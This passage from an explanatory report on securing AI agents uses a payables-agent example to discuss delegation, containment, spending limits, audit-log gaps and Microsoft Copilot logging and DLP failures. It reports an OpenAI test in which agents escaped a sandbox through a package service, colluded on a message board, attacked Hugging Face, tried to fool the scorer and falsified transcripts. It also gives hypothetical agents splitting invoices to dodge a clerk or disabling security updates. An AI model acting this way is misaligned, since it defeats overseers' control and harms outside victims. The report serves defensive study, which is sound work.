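The formula is harder to apply when no clerk starts the task. The payables agent often starts work when an email arrives from a supplier, who has no rights in the payment system. The company could use the owner's permissions as *U*, but the head of accounts payable probably has more access than any clerk, so *U* would hardly restrict the agent. Or it could leave out *U* and write *G* and *T* more strictly. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* raises the related difficulty that an agent may act for several people within one task.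 If two clerks from different departments share a conversation with the agent, it would need to keep their permissions separate and keep what it reads for one out of its answers to the other.

The formula also does not limit totals unless someone adds a running count. An agent with a 5,000-euro ceiling could settle a 12,000-euro invoice in three payments of 4,000 euros, even though the invoice should have gone to a clerk. Combined information can likewise be more sensitive than its parts. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the combined answer. For instance, a clerk might be allowed to see each supplier's prices one at a time, but not a ranking of all suppliers by profit margin.

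### When A calls B and B calls C

Suppose the company splits the job among three agents. Agent A receives the invoice and asks agent B to validate it, and B then asks agent C to pay. By the time the request reaches the payment system, three agents are between it and the clerk.

It is easiest to pass the clerk's token from agent to agent. But the payment system then can't identify which agent is using it, and agent B, which only needed to read documents, holds a token that can move money. It is safer for each agent to exchange the token it received for a new one that works only at the next step. The OAuth token exchange standard allows the new token to list the earlier agents, but only for information. The receiving system must base its decision only on the subject and the current actor. If agent A has been compromised, its name may therefore appear in the record without affecting whether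 the payment goes through.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes a stricter design in which each handover carries a signed record of who authorised whom, when and with what scope. No agent in the chain could give itself or the next agent more authority than it had received. Any system at the end of the chain could verify the whole history without consulting a central registry.

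However, strict narrowing creates a problem for specialised agents. B checks invoices, so it has no permission to make payments. If the company applies the formula to the whole chain, it intersects the permissions of A, B and C with those of the clerk and the task, and C can't pay anyone because B can't. If the company instead lets C use its own payment permission whenever B asks, anyone who fools B can cause a payment. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

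One solution is to separate carrying a permission from using it. A could give B a signed grant that only C can use, to pay up to 4,200 euros for invoice 1187 to the account on file. B could pass the grant on but could not spend it or increase the amount. Another solution is to avoid the chain, so that A gets B's findings and then sends the payment request to C itself. This is simpler to secure, but A must have all the steps planned in advance, which gives up some of the flexibility that made separate agents attractive.

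Revocation is also slower in a chain. Suppose the owner disables A at 10:00, while C holds a grant valid until 10:10. A payment system that verifies grants without a registry will keep accepting C's grant until it expires. The system could check a list of cancelled grants, but that brings back the central lookup the design was meant to avoid.

Chains that cross company boundaries are harder still, because the bank would have to trust another firm's token issuer and agree on what its permissions mean. WorkOS, which sells identity software, tells customers whose systems depend on deep chains to "expect to pioneer", and says NIST considers this an open question. Booth and colleagues ask how to handle delegation "on behalf of" someone, but do not single out chains. NIST's August post does mention call chains, and points to Transaction Tokens, a specification for passing authorisation details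 along so that authority shrinks with each delegation.

### NIST's position and its critics

Booth and colleagues published their concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until April 2. They propose a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents, and it would produce a practical guide. The project would cover agents in organisations that control both the agents and the systems they use. Possible use cases are office work, security analysis and software development. The initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so the project would cover the payables agent but not a supplier's agent that negotiates with it.

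Much of the paper consists of fairly basic questions on topics including identification, authentication, authorisation, auditing and prompt injection. Booth and colleagues ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how it can prove its authority for a specific action, and how it might convey the intent of its actions. Besides OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, the standards under consideration include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and relies on OAuth for permission. They also include Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, objects and policies as a graph and can update permissions when an event occurs.

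By August, after reading the comments, NIST argued that many uses of agents can rely on the delegation patterns that already let people share access to digital tools. It said companies are repeating old mistakes by sharing credentials, using keys that last too long, granting access that is too broad, and depending too heavily on people to approve requests. The remedies are mostly old as well. NIST also identified some newer risks. For example, an MCP feature called elicitation lets an agent ask its user for more information in the middle of a task, and the agent might ask for a password. The protocol includes a specific warning against using the feature for sensitive information.

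*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position, calling OAuth, OpenID Connect (a sign-in standard built on OAuth) and SAML (an older one) "fundamentally inadequate" for systems of many interacting agents. It argues that these standards were designed for human users and fixed machine identities, while agents are short-lived and depend on one another.

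The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because NIST's claim concerns many uses, not all, and NIST expects the standards to evolve. NIST has the better argument for one payables agent inside one company, since published standards cover nearly every step described above. The critics have a stronger case when changing groups of agents belong to several companies, and NIST itself points to specifications that are still being developed. South (2025) makes a similar distinction in a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind OpenID Connect. The paper describes resources already available for securing today's agents, but treats delegated authority and access control at large scale as longer-term problems.

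A published standard also has no effect until organisations implement it. In its March 2026 response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a mismatch between the detailed control that people expect from identity systems and what organisations have implemented. For example, a company may have a policy engine that can evaluate a 4,200-euro payment to a particular account, but a ten-year-old finance system that supports only two permissions, "may pay" and "may not pay". Replacing OAuth with a newer framework would not solve this problem.

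NIST has continued to build on existing standards. On September 15, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. On October 27, Booth (2026) and three co-authors published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series that began in August. Its planned topic, according to the first post, was principles for durable agent design.

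### Anthropic's guide and a working platform

Companies that build agents have reached similar conclusions. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (May 27, 2026) announces a guide with three tiers of security, matched to an organisation's maturity and tolerance for risk, and eight phases for implementing them. The phases cover identity, access, isolation, controls on inputs and outputs, and protection of the agent's memory. Anthropic calls for cryptographically based identities and permissions limited to each task. It also sells agents and a security product, so it benefits if companies believe they can deploy agents safely.

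According to *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide*, by the access-control vendor Pomerium, Anthropic's guide puts identity first because access rules, useful audit trails and the attribution of actions all depend on it. Anthropic's announcement lists the guide's tiers as Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, but a passage that Pomerium quotes from the guide calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. In that passage, Anthropic expects today's higher tiers to become lower ones over time, so a company that reaches one tier can't assume it has finished.

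The news site ForkLog reports that even the lowest tier includes a unique cryptographic identity for each running copy of an agent, short-lived tokens, a block on anything that no rule expressly allows, and role-based access control. Role-based access control is weaker than permissions for each task, because a role would give the payables agent an accounts-payable worker's rights on every invoice, all day. A company could therefore meet this part of the lowest tier without defining *T* in the formula.

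The guide also uses the term "least agency". Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, written for heads of security, describes this as granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task. ForkLog's summary adds limits on what an agent does and how often it calls its tools. Least privilege might let the payables agent use the payment tool, while least agency would also restrict it to one payment per invoice. A call limit like that would prevent the burst of 40 payments in ten minutes.

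*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that combines several of these ideas. When a message arrives, the platform starts a separate copy of the agent for that user and task and gives it its own X.509 identity. A gateway reads this identity from the connection and passes it on, so every later service can identify the agent that made the request. Rules allow each agent to reach only the services it needs. By default, the platform stops the copy and deletes its network identity after five minutes without activity.

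Agyn also keeps passwords and keys away from the model. It places each one only in the container that needs it, usually the one that connects to a tool, and never in the container that runs the agent. A planted instruction can't make the model reveal a password it has never received, though it might still cause the model to call the tool that uses that password.

People have defined roles too. Owners, maintainers and participants have different rights to configure an agent or talk to it. Teams define the agent's instructions, tools and limits in code, so colleagues can review a change before it takes effect. If someone gave the payables agent access to the contract archive, the company could see who had proposed the change and who had approved it.

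The design has gaps that matter for oversight. Each new copy of the agent gets a new identity, but the platform reattaches the agent's existing files and conversation history. A harmful note the agent saved on Monday could therefore affect a copy with a fresh certificate on Tuesday. The service restrictions that Benkovich and Valkov describe also apply to the agent rather than to a particular invoice, so they resemble *G* more than *T*. Benkovich and Valkov list narrower network rules, hard spending caps and wider coverage of the permission system as unfinished work.

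The evidence from Agyn's developers is a comparison of five platforms on seven features. Only Agyn has all seven, but the developers chose the features and rated the platforms themselves. They claim that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. The design gives reasons to expect this, but they report no test in which anyone attacked the system.

### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

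Least privilege works only if somebody knows what the agent's task requires. This is usually possible with ordinary software. A payroll program, for example, reads the same tables every month. But an agent decides on its steps as it works. If an invoice doesn't match its purchase order, the payables agent might need the contract, then the delivery records, then a year-old email about a discount. If an administrator grants access only to the usual systems, the agent will get stuck on difficult invoices, where the clerk most needs help. But granting access to everything the agent might ever need would open most of the finance department's records to it.

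Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable. Granting generous permissions is a risky solution because, according to NIST's August post, agents may try several routes to a goal, use unexpected tools or data, and cause damage such as deleting entire datasets.

The usual reply is to stop granting permissions in advance. SpruceID, an identity company, suggested in its comment to NIST that an agent should have a lasting identity tied to its organisation but temporary capabilities limited to a task. 1Password, which sells password and access management, argues for permissions that adapt in real time to an agent's behaviour.

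The payables agent would start the day with an identity and almost no access rights. When invoice 1187 arrives, the company's software opens a task and lets the agent read the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's record. If the figures match, the software adds the right to make one payment. If they don't, the agent can request the contract, and the policy engine can grant the request because the contract concerns the same supplier. All these rights end when the task closes. If the agent were hijacked, it could do very little without an open task, and during a task it could reach only one supplier's records.

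This is a real improvement, but someone or something still has to decide what each task needs. If the agent writes its own request, a planted instruction can influence it. For example, the agent might read in a supplier's email that the account has changed, then ask for permission to pay the new account. If the decision is based on fixed rules, somebody has to write rules for every kind of task, which is close to specifying the tasks in advance. Rules such as "any record of this supplier" can be more general than a list of systems, so they will handle more unexpected cases, but not all of them.

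A clerk could instead decide whether to approve the agent's requests. If the agent handles 40 invoices a day and makes ten tool calls for each, approving every call would mean 400 decisions a day, leaving little reason to use the agent. If the clerk approves only unusual permissions, and one invoice in 20 needs one, the clerk makes two decisions a day and can review each properly. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as another way to reduce the number of requests, but a plan helps only while the agent can keep to it, and problem invoices often require the agent to depart from it.

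The reply also holds only if the underlying systems can enforce such narrow permissions. If the finance system cannot restrict a payment to one supplier and one account, the company needs to put an enforcement point in front of it that can, and block every route that bypasses that point. Even then, as Anthropic concedes, access controls won't stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. For example, the agent could pay 4,200 euros into the right supplier's account for goods that never arrived.

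## The case for assuming failure and limiting the damage

An agent that pays the right supplier for goods that never arrived has broken no access rule and may have sent no suspicious message. People who favour containment expect failures like this. They argue that nobody can yet verify an agent's behaviour well enough to rely on it. A company should therefore decide how much it can afford to lose, build the deployment so that the agent can't lose more than that, and prepare to repair the damage.

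The alternative is testing, which takes a great many runs to rule out rare failures. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The payables agent handles 40 invoices a day, or roughly 10,000 a year. To show that it mishandles fewer than one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean runs, and it could still expect up to one failure a year. The result would also hold only for invoices like those in the test, and an attacker will try to write a different kind.

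The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies are just as pessimistic about the tests. Test results may change with small differences in wording or between scenarios, and may reflect only part of the conditions in a real deployment. The agencies say these gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably. They add that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

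A spending limit is much easier to check, because an engineer can try to exceed it. It also works the same way whether an attacker has hijacked the agent, the model has misread an invoice, or a programmer has made a mistake. The best argument for containment is that one limit protects against many causes of failure, including some that nobody has thought of.

Containment overlaps with access control, since narrow permissions also limit damage. The main difference is that an engineer who relies on access control tries to get the permissions right, while one who assumes failure expects at least one to be wrong and asks what will stop the agent after that.

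### The five-country guidance

The main statement of this view is the agencies' *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced its release on May 1 (CISA, 2026).

The agencies sort the risks into five categories. One is privilege risk, which arises when an agent has more access than it needs. In their example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

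Design and configuration risks come from choices made at set-up. For example, weak separation between agents could let an attacker move from a customer-support agent to the ones that handle billing and refunds. Behaviour risks concern what an agent does with the access it has. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. An agent under strain might give a false answer, which the next agent treats as true and passes on. Accountability risks arise when it is hard to tell afterwards which component or decision caused a mistake.

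The agencies conclude that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They accept that this may mean using fewer agents, and suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. For simple invoices, a company could use an ordinary program that pays if the invoice matches the purchase order.

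The agencies call for strong identities, monitoring and human oversight as well as containment. Their scenarios are hypothetical, so they illustrate how agents could fail but not how often they do.

### What each measure limits

Isolation limits which systems a failure can reach. The payables agent might run in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) that can connect only to the mailbox, the purchase orders and the payment system. The agencies also recommend denying agents write access to logs, so that a compromised agent can't erase the evidence.

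A single-use environment limits how long a failure lasts. The company starts a fresh environment for invoice 1187 and destroys it when the task ends, along with anything an attacker planted there. This works only if nothing harmful carries over to later tasks, as a planted note could on Agyn.

A network allowlist limits where data can go by listing the few addresses the agent may contact. A monitored gateway blocks all other connections, so a hijacked payables agent couldn't upload supplier contracts to an unknown server. But the mail server has to be on the list, so the agent could email the contracts instead. Any other permitted service that can pass data on is also a possible way out.

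Restricting what agents can send each other limits how far a failure spreads. Suppose the agent that reads invoices may send the paying agent only a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount and a date. A sentence planted in an invoice can't reach the paying agent, because the message has no field for free text. But the reading agent can still pass on a wrong amount, and it can't explain an unusual case to the paying agent.

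Staging an action leaves time to cancel it. If the agent queues its payments for release at 16:00, a clerk who notices a problem at 15:00 can delete them. Once the money has reached a fraudster's account, the company may never recover it. The agencies advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring a person's approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Some actions can't be made reversible. If the agent emails one supplier's prices to a competitor, the company can't make the competitor forget them.

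A halt mechanism limits how long the agent keeps acting after someone decides to stop it. It should block tool calls and withdraw credentials, because the model may not follow a written instruction to stop. Halting can also cause errors. For example, if the agent stops after a bank has accepted a payment but before recording it, it may pay the same invoice again after a restart. The payment system can prevent this by refusing a second payment for the same invoice number.

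Companies should work out in advance what a halt would do. Saul (2026), who leads the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to security incidents, recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what the company can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

Restoring an agent to a clean state limits the lasting damage from a failure. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one known to behave well. For the payables agent, the company would also have to replace the agent's credentials, clear its memory and check every record it had changed since the failure began. Unless the company knows when that was, it cannot be sure which records to check or which backup is clean.

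### The largest loss before a halt

Spending and rate limits put a number on the worst case. Suppose a fault or an attacker again makes the payables agent send 5,000 euros every 15 seconds, and the company can't recover any of the money. Without a daily limit, the largest loss is

*L* = *c* × *r* × *t*

where *c* is the ceiling per payment, *r* is the number of payments per minute and *t* is the number of minutes until the payments stop. The agent makes four payments a minute, so the company loses 20,000 euros a minute.

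Suppose the payment system also refuses to send more than 100,000 euros in any 24 hours. That limit covers a normal day of 40 invoices averaging 2,500 euros.

| How long the payments continue | Largest loss without a daily limit | Largest loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 15,000 euros | 15,000 euros |
| 30 minutes | 600,000 euros | 100,000 euros |
| Overnight (14 hours) | 16.8 million euros | 100,000 euros |
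| A weekend (62 hours) | 74.4 million euros | 300,000 euros |

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds once someone has decided to intervene. A halt that fast saves the company little if nobody notices the problem until morning. The daily limit takes effect after five minutes, whether or not anyone has noticed. The company can add another limit by keeping only a few days' money in the account the agent pays from.

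If the limit resets at midnight instead of covering any 24-hour period, the agent could spend 100,000 euros just before midnight and another 100,000 just after. The payment system must also keep one total for all copies of the agent, because ten copies with separate totals could spend a million euros a day.

The limit also holds up legitimate payments. If suppliers send invoices worth 180,000 euros on the last day of the month, 80,000 euros' worth have to wait or be handled by a clerk. The five countries' agencies ask organisations to accept this loss of efficiency.

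A daily limit does little against a slow fraud. If the agent sends one false payment of 4,200 euros each working day, the company loses 1.05 million euros over 250 working days, and the false payments alone stay far below the limit. Only detection can end such a fraud, so the company still needs to supervise what the agent does, even with containment in place.

### The October 2026 key practices

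*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US National Security Agency and CISA, sets out a similar approach. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. They call these "super intelligence (SI) agents" and say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. An agent that pays small invoices barely fits that description, if at all, but its owner can use many of the same controls.

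The technical controls include least privilege, single-use infrastructure, restricted communication between agents, network allowlists, monitored gateways and ways to stop agents quickly. The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The May guidance assumed only that agents may behave unexpectedly. Operators should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work after an incident.

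NIST and its partners define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those controls may define the scope of the task or allow people to oversee it. In a near-miss, there was a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident, but none occurred.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies therefore treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, since an attacker directed it, and they don't regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. They distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's systems without anyone directing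 it to.

If a hidden line in an invoice makes the payables agent pay a fraudster, that is an attack under these definitions, not a control incident. If the agent decides by itself to split a 12,000-euro invoice into three payments to avoid involving a clerk, that could be a control incident. The agencies mention unauthorised financial transactions as an example.

The distinction helps researchers count how often agents exceed their instructions without outside interference. It is less useful to a finance department in the first hour, because the bank statement may look much the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires knowing why the agent acted, which is often the hardest thing to verify. The department should be able to halt the agent and start recovery without knowing the cause.

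Another criticism, made by Parnes (2026) in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, is that the practices leave outsiders harmed by an agent "dangerously exposed". The practices do include coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but they are voluntary and mainly address the organisations whose agents cause the harm.

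A victim therefore needs its own plan. In a self-assessment, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks whether a company's plan covers a breach of its systems by a vendor's internal test, including who to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers. Limits on an agent can also leave outsiders unprotected. A daily spending cap protects the payables agent's owner but does nothing for a supplier whose confidential prices the agent has leaked.

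### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well several models could attack software, and had left off some of its usual safeguards to do so. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. It had no direct internet access, but it could use an internal service that supplied software packages.

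Some of the tasks may have had no solution. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant them to work alone, but they used the package service to exchange messages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face using credentials that people had left exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained limited internal data and copied four private code repositories.

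*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had good access but worked under constraints. They spent six days in total at OpenAI, unpaid and mostly between July 7 and 13, and did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed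 nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

The incident supports the claim that nobody can yet predict agents' behaviour well enough to rely on those predictions. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One stopped to consider whether it was authorised to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. A tester who had seen only the agents that refused would have been misled about how the others would behave.

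The containment also failed, because the sandbox blocked direct access to the internet but the package service had its own access and became the way out. This is the same weakness as the mail server on the payables agent's allowlist, on a much larger scale. OpenAI concludes that no one should assume any single control is fully robust, and that each security goal needs several independent controls. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, which is a good reason to keep an independent record that agents can't alter.

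OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents earlier. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out the package service, OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and began rebuilding it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

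The rebuild had cleared the old messages, but the model behind most of the activity had trained while agents could use the earlier board. OpenAI had restored the service without dealing with what the model may have learned. Material from the earlier attacks also remained in storage, and on July 19 agents running a different internal model found it and used it to regain administrator access.

Detection was slow. The agents first broke into Hugging Face on July 11, and Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on July 16. On July 19, OpenAI received the alert that led to its own discovery, which it connected to the Hugging Face incident the next day. For several days, Hugging Face was responding to an attack without knowing that it came from another company's test.

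To clean up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected computer cluster. By July 23 it had reported shutting down the family of research models and had locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Another version turned up and ran until July 29.

Most companies' agents work under quite different conditions. OpenAI had asked these agents to attack software and was running them without the usual protections. In a later test, it found that the instructions and surrounding software used in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. This suggests that an ordinary deployment is much safer, but that its safety depends heavily on how it is set up. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach,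 2026) reports a similar view from security executives. They say such cases may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test advanced cyber models, but that businesses can no longer assume a provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs.

### What OpenAI changed

On June 27, OpenAI staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity when its most severe alerts go off, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

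The company also requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates tool-using models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that judgement after the event, knowing what to look for. OpenAI later announced a central halt system that also stops models' output if the system itself fails.

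OpenAI also slowed some of its training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 18, sets out plans to secure its research environments and expand monitoring. The company paused reinforcement learning, one form of training, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on the most advanced models. It describes a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, as a goal.

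OpenAI restricted outgoing connections and put two independent layers of network isolation around risky work. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that by October the company had also built offline environments for training and evaluation, and had its strongest models try to break out. The findings listed include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI found these weaknesses after months of strengthening its defences, so a business that isolates an agent should test the isolation before relying on it. For the payables agent, the business could start by attempting a payment of 5,001 euros, a payment beyond the daily limit, and a connection to an address that isn't on the list.

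## Whether logs and blocking rules do what they report

All three views of oversight depend on logs and blocking rules, so companies have reason to test them, as OpenAI tested its isolation by having its models try to escape. Two failures in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant show that a log or a rule can look normal to an administrator when it isn't working.

### Four properties of a log

Suppose the payables agent's log lists 40 payments for yesterday. The log is complete if it includes every payment the agent made. It is accurate if each entry matches what happened, and it has integrity if nobody has changed or removed an entry since the software wrote it. Its attribution is correct if each entry names the agent or person that made the payment.

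A log can have some of these properties without the others. If the agent made a 41st payment that was not logged, the 40 entries may still be accurate, unaltered and correctly attributed. If a clerk made one of the 40 payments using the agent's credential, only the attribution of that payment is wrong.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions. It gives the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but not the query or the data returned, so an auditor can see that the call happened but can't reconstruct it. The paper also proves that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If payment entries leave out the recipient's account, for instance, nobody can use them to confirm that the agent paid only accounts on file. Only two of the existing approaches surveyed in the paper offered any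 way to detect tampering.

Attribution also seems weak in practice. In a March 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Aembit, which sells identity management for software, commissioned the survey and benefits from this finding, but the finding is consistent with NIST's observation that people commonly share their credentials with agents.

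### The missing file names of 2025

When Copilot summarises a file for someone, Microsoft's audit log should record the interaction and name the file. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was trying to generate log entries to test a product when he noticed that the log sometimes did not do this. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that a user could cause the gap deliberately with a simple request, but it could also happen by accident.

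Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. Microsoft began trying to reproduce it on July 7, and by July 10 Copilot's behaviour had changed. On August 2 Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on August 17 and that he could publish on August 18. His account describes what triggered the gap but not the fault in Microsoft's software.

According to heise's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, had demonstrated the fault at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, before Korman reported it. Customers may therefore have had incomplete logs for a year or more.

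Microsoft rated the vulnerability "important" but not "critical". It declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, because the fix would reach customers automatically. On August 14 it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers.

Copilot can reach only what the signed-in user may already see, as Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) points out, so the flaw gave no one access to new files. But companies keep audit logs largely to find out what authorised people do. If an employee opened the customer list shortly before joining a competitor, the company would want to know, even if the employee was allowed to open it. Office365ITPros tested Copilot after the fix and found the file names in the new entries. The test could not show which names were missing from the old ones, and a customer who was never told of the flaw would have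 had no reason to look.

*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), from the monitoring company Datadog's Security Labs, reports that in August 2025 four types of administrative change in Microsoft's Copilot Studio produced no log entries, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's sign-in requirement, turned off its conversation logging and published the new version without any of these changes appearing in the log, then questioned the agent anonymously.

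Microsoft also rated this flaw "important" and fixed it by early October. In November, Datadog found that two of the four types were again failing to appear consistently in the log. Microsoft worked on another fix, but in March 2026 it said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. To test the log, Datadog's researchers made the changes themselves, waited 24 hours and compared their changes with the log. Any customer can do the same, though the test covers only the actions the customer thinks to try.

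### The labelled emails of 2026

In the second Copilot failure, a blocking rule did not work. Companies can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps Copilot from processing any email or document labelled "Confidential". Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows what should happen when such a rule works. The writer sent a labelled email about an invented project and asked Copilot Chat about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content.

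On January 21, 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite rules meant to block this. Microsoft's advisory of February 3 blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. Microsoft was distributing a fix by February 10 and expected to finish by February 24. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that the news site BleepingComputer brought the problem to wider attention on February 18.

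Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know when the fault began. Some reports give January 21, but that is when customers first complained. Microsoft has not said how many organisations the fault affected. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reports that Britain's National Health Service flagged the issue internally, and that customers had configured their labels and DLP rules correctly, so an administrator who checked the settings would have found nothing to correct.

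Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". It also acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the protected content. Knutsson (2026), *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, quotes the statement in full.

The customers had set a rule limiting what Copilot could process. The rule was still switched on, but it didn't stop Copilot from processing the emails. The point about authorisation is fair, since the users had written the emails themselves, but it doesn't answer the customers' complaint, because their rule didn't concern who could read the emails.

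The same fault could do more damage in an agent. Copilot Chat showed each summary to the person who had written the email, but an agent that read a confidential draft could include the draft's contents in a message to a supplier.

Knutsson advises customers to search Copilot's audit log to find out whether it summarised labelled emails. This is sensible, but it relies on a log that left out file names until the previous August. It would be safer to test the rule directly by placing a harmless labelled email in every folder and asking Copilot about each one. Office365ITPros notes that Sent Items would have been an easy folder to check.

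### What a hash chain can prove

Neither Copilot failure involved anyone tampering with a log, but companies often describe their logs as "tamper-proof" as if that settled whether they can be trusted. The usual technique is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and a good function makes it infeasible to find a different text that gives it too. In a hash-chained log, each record's code also depends on the code before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, uses a formula that amounts to

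*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is record number *i* in a standard format, *h*ᵢ is its hash, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*₀.

SHA-256 is too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a simpler hash. The starting value is 1. Each payment's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the amount in euros and dividing by 997. For the first payment, of 1,200 euros, 7 × 1 + 1,200 is 1,207, which leaves a remainder of 210. Suppose someone later changes the second payment from 4,200 to 2,400 euros.

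| Record | Original payment | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 euros | 210 | 210 |
| 2 | 4,200 euros | 685 | 879 |
| 3 | 900 euros | 710 | 74 |

If the forger changes only the amount, an auditor who recalculates the hash of record 2 gets 879, finds 685 in the log and knows something is wrong. A more careful forger also replaces the hashes of records 2 and 3, so the log contains 210, 879 and 74, which are consistent with each other. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the latest original hash, 710, kept where the forger can't change it. The auditor would also need that copy to detect the deletion of record 3, because the remaining two records would still form a valid chain.

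Now suppose the agent also paid 5,000 euros to a fraudster between the second and third payments, and the software never recorded it. The log still contains 210, 685 and 710, and the auditor's copy still matches. The chain covers only the records that entered it, so the auditor can't use it to detect an unrecorded event.

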